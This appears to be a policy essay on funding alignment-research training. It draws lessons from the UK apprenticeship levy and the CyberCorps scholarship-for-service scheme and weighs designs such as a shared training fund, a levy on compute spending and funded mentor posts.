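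The levy does not explain all of this, because at about the same time the government tightened the rules on what counts as an apprenticeship and asked smaller employers to pay part of the cost. Dickerson and McIntosh tried to isolate the levy's effect by comparing employers that paid it with similar ones that did not, between 2015/16 and 2018/19. Both groups moved from lower-level apprenticeships to higher-level ones, but employers that paid the levy cut lower-level apprenticeships by less and increased higher-level ones by more. They call their evidence "strongly suggestive" of a net positive effect, but warn that they could not fully separate the levy's effect from that of the other reforms.

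That comparison probably makes the levy look more effective than it was. Employers too small to owe it relied on the government for 95% of their training costs, and some seem to have had trouble getting the money. If expensive courses at large employers used up the funds, the levy reduced training in the group that the study used for comparison. Large employers would then look better even if total training had not changed.

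Relabelling is a further reason for doubt. *Apprenticeship levy*, by CIPD, the professional body for human resources, says official reports confirmed warnings that employers would rename existing courses to get their money back. According to CIPD, the courses employers converted included accountancy and management. An employer that had been paying for its accountants' exams could now charge them to the levy.

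Dickerson and McIntosh found no substantial difference between the two groups in training other than apprenticeships, but this does not rule out relabelling. If employers had converted old courses into apprenticeships, their other training should have fallen, but the data could miss that fall. London Economics, which helped to build the data, describes the training records as covering publicly funded courses. A course that an employer had previously paid for itself would not have appeared in those records until it became an apprenticeship, so relabelling would look like new training.

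Much of the money also went to people who were already well qualified. The Fabian Society calculates that in 2023–24, £430 million paid for apprenticeships for people who already had a degree-level qualification. An employer that has already paid the levy will pick whichever course benefits it most, and that may well be a management course for someone it knows and expects to keep.

Other employers left the money unspent. The National Audit Office found that levy-paying employers used only 9% of their available funds in 2017–18. That was the levy's first full year, and employers had two years to spend each payment, but LSE Business Review later reported that they were still not spending all of it in time.

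The Growth and Skills Levy, which replaced the earlier levy in 2026, addresses some of these problems. The factsheet *Growth and Skills Levy reforms* says the government will cover all training costs for new apprentices under 25. For those aged 25 and over, an employer that has used up its levy funds must now pay 25% of the cost instead of 5%. The 10% top-up ended in August 2026, and new funds expire after 12 months instead of 24, according to the Department for Education's *Growth and Skills Levy*. The earlier deadline should reduce unspent balances, but it also gives employers another reason to relabel training they already have.

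The new levy can pay for short courses lasting from a week to a few months, but no longer for master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 and over (Energy UK, 2025). Google DeepMind has a large staff in London and presumably pays the levy. Nearly everyone it might train in alignment research is a graduate over 22, so the levy can no longer fund the kind of apprenticeship that would suit them best. This restriction makes sense if the aim is to help young people into work, but it also shows that a national scheme may be a poor fit for an occupation of a few hundred people.

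### CyberCorps and the hiring freeze

CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service gives American students up to three years of funding, including a stipend, for degrees in cybersecurity. In return, they must work in an approved cybersecurity job, usually in the federal government, for as long as the scholarship lasted. They have 18 months after graduating to start, according to the National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026). Those who don't serve must repay the money. If they don't repay it, the scholarship becomes a federal loan, with interest running from the date of the award.

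For most of its history the scheme did what Congress wanted. More than 6,100 students have enrolled since 2001, and the National Security Agency alone has hired 846 of them. About 81% of those who found a first job between 2015 and October 2025 did so within six months of graduating. In NSF's evaluation, 72% of supervisors rated the scheme's graduates above other staff in similar jobs.

NSF gives a placement rate of 95.3%, or 4,724 of 4,959 graduates. This excludes 410 graduates who were still looking and had not reached the deadline. Counting them as unplaced lowers the rate to 88%. If all 410 found approved jobs, the rate would be almost 96%, so it depends heavily on whether the government is hiring.

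This largely stopped in 2025, when the new administration froze federal hiring and cut staff, and agencies withdrew offers they had already made to CyberCorps students. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* describes students whose scholarships, often worth six figures, were due to turn into loans because the only approved employers would not hire them. Many regretted signing up, and one spoke of risking "lifelong debt because of the whims of someone else". More than 200 had organised to look for a way out.

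The government responded slowly. In November 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs the scheme with NSF, planned a "mass deferment" of the deadlines, according to Nextgov's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025). Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency offered 100 internships the following month. The agency cancelled them in April 2026 when its parent department ran out of funding, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*.

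That month, OPM's *Advisory Board Meeting* (2026) listed more than 700 scholars seeking placement. An official told CyberScoop that nearly all eligible participants would have places within a couple of months. But on 2 June, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026) still listed 549 people whom agencies could hire immediately. Scott Kupor, who heads OPM, urged agencies to use this list before advertising new posts. At the end of July, OPM again encouraged agencies to hire through the scheme, according to Nextgov's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing plans* (2026).

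The trucking company that charged drivers for leaving early had jobs for them, but CyberCorps students bear the risk of a hiring freeze, which they can neither predict nor insure against. The government that imposes the freeze is also their creditor. Some students suggested waiving repayment for anyone who cannot find an approved job, or offering scholarships only where a job is waiting. Either change would move the risk to the government.

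Taxpayers lose as well. The Defense Department has a similar scheme and budgets more than $100,000 a year for each scholarship. Senator Gillibrand's office published a letter warning that a hiring freeze would send most of the scheme's graduates to private industry. Their training would then benefit the companies that hired them instead of the Defense Department, as Congress intended.

It is hard to know how much CyberCorps adds to the government workforce in normal times. Some of the students who spoke to CyberScoop had always wanted to work for the government, and some of them would presumably have done so without a scholarship. Others had not considered it until they needed to pay for a degree. In an NSF survey of 440 people who had finished their service one to eight years earlier, about half had left their first position within three years. That includes people who moved to a different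 job at the same agency, so it doesn't show how many left government. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has called for more effort to retain CyberCorps graduates.

A similar scheme for alignment researchers would have a different weakness, because the people labs most want could easily buy their way out. CyberCorps graduates with doctorates earn an average of about $115,000 in their first jobs, while Anthropic's advertised range for alignment researchers starts at $350,000. Someone who owed $200,000 could take the lab's job and clear the debt from the extra pay in about a year and a half, even if that pay were taxed at 40%. The obligation would therefore mainly bind people without such offers. It would still work for people who prefer public service, but many of them would serve without it.

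### What governments spend on alignment

Public money for alignment goes mostly to research. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from government, companies and philanthropic funders, and it had grown to £27 million by February 2026. It offers research projects computing power and grants of up to £1 million. In the United States, NSF and Open Philanthropy set up a $20 million research programme on the safety of machine-learning systems in 2023. The Canadian and German governments' commitments to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, are larger than these two programmes combined.

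Some of this money pays for training indirectly. For example, a two-year grant of $1 million might include $600,000 for experienced researchers, $250,000 for computing and $150,000 for a doctoral student. Only the student's share looks like training, and part of that pays for research. If the student's research is worth $100,000, the grant has spent $50,000 on training, plus the value of any time the senior researchers give the student. A funder that reported the whole $1 million as spending on new talent could overstate the true figure by up to 20 times.

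Britain comes closest to funding the training itself. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, pays for centres that admit doctoral students each year and cover their fees and stipends. King's College London and Imperial College opened one in safe and trusted AI in 2019, and the University of York opened another in 2024 on the safety of autonomous systems. These subjects are broader than alignment, so a student who learns to prove that a delivery robot will stop for pedestrians has useful skills but may never have worked with a large language model.

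American public funding specifically for alignment training seems to be very small. CyberCorps has paid for six university courses on AI and security, including one called AI Alignment for Safe Downstream Applications. The scheme was renamed CyberAICorps in 2026 and now covers the security of AI systems. In July, NSF announced the first awards under the new name, which are meant to prepare students to build AI systems that can resist attack. That work overlaps only partly with alignment. The European Union funds doctoral networks in any scientific subject, so alignment can compete for funding, but there seems to be no EU scheme reserved for it.

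Public employers also provide training that isn't listed in any training budget. The AI Security Institute lends mentors to MATS and teaches its own junior staff. A lab that later hires someone the institute trained benefits from training British taxpayers paid for.

A shortage of applicants does not seem to be the obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports 3,700 applicants for a nonprofit-run fellowship in AI safety policy. The fellowship teaches people to develop policy proposals, not to do alignment research. But its applicant numbers, like those for MATS and Anthropic, suggest that a government could fill a new programme many times over and still lack people to teach in it.

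### What would suit a few rich labs with few mentors

When mentors are scarce, paying for training places raises the price of mentors more than it raises the number of trainees. The figures in the subsidy example could easily arise this way. Suppose 45 senior researchers take two juniors each, which makes 90 places. A subsidy of $10,000 a place encourages labs to offer more, but higher pay or lighter duties persuade only five more people to supervise. The field gets ten extra places, and most of the $1 million goes to the labs and to people who were already mentoring. Surgical training is similarly limited by the number of operations that trainees can take part in.

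The same $1 million might do more if it paid for mentors' time. A fifth of an alignment researcher's working year costs $85,000 at the middle of Anthropic's pay range, so the money would cover about 12 researchers for a day a week. They could supervise around 23 juniors for four hours a week each, at roughly $43,000 per junior. If half of those hours would have gone to mentoring anyway, the cost per extra trainee doubles to $85,000, only slightly less than under the subsidy for places.

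One advantage of a levy is that the labs pay. At the British rate, a lab that employs 2,000 people at an average of $400,000 would owe about $4 million a year, enough for 28 fellowships at $140,000. But Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, which at that price comes to at least $28 million in under two years. A lab with a program that size could reclaim its whole levy by listing fellowships it already runs, so the levy would give it no reason to train anyone else. A lab that trained nobody might write off the $4 million.

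The British design causes much of this trouble because each employer has its own account. A levy could instead go into a common fund that pays whichever lab did the training, wherever the researcher now works. In the running example, the lab that provides a year of training loses an expected $56,000 of the return to rivals. If the fund paid the lab that amount for each junior who learned to lead projects, the lab would recover the employers' whole $300,000 share and would be willing to provide training that cost up to $300,000. Rivals would pay, through the levy, for training that benefits them. Because a lab would owe the same levy whether or not it hired a particular researcher, the levy would not discourage useful moves between labs, whereas a non-compete or a repayment agreement can.

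Such a fund would be easier to run for a handful of labs than for thousands of employers. An outside panel could interview a few dozen candidates a year and read their writing, which would make it harder for a lab to relabel ordinary promotions as training. It would be more difficult to decide who deserves credit for someone who has had a mentor at MATS, a supervisor at a university and a manager at a lab. The fund would correct only for rivals' gains, so taxpayers or a higher levy would have to add to the payments to account for benefits to the public.

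A government that set up a levy would need authority over the labs. Britain could charge DeepMind and the London offices of American labs, but much of the mentoring happens in San Francisco. A levy on pay would also make alignment researchers slightly more expensive to employ, even though its purpose is to increase their number. A levy on labs' computing spending would avoid that. At a rate of 0.1%, a lab that spent $10 billion a year on computing would owe $10 million.

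Service obligations are the least useful way to increase training across the field, since labs can pay off the obligation of anyone they want to hire. They make more sense for a public body that needs its own evaluators. The AI Security Institute could fund 20 doctoral students a year and guarantee each a job. This would avoid the main failure of CyberCorps, as long as a new government kept the guarantee. If outside evaluators such as METR also counted as approved employers, students would depend less on a single budget.

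Those 20 students would still need supervisors, so a government short of mentors might do better to put the obligation on senior people. It could pay an experienced researcher a lab salary for two years at a university or public institute, on condition that they supervise four juniors at a time. At the middle of Anthropic's salary range, this would cost $850,000, or about $106,000 per junior per year, and the researcher would also produce research. The post would add to the field's training only if it attracted someone who had been doing little mentoring, since otherwise it would move a mentor from a lab's juniors to the government's.
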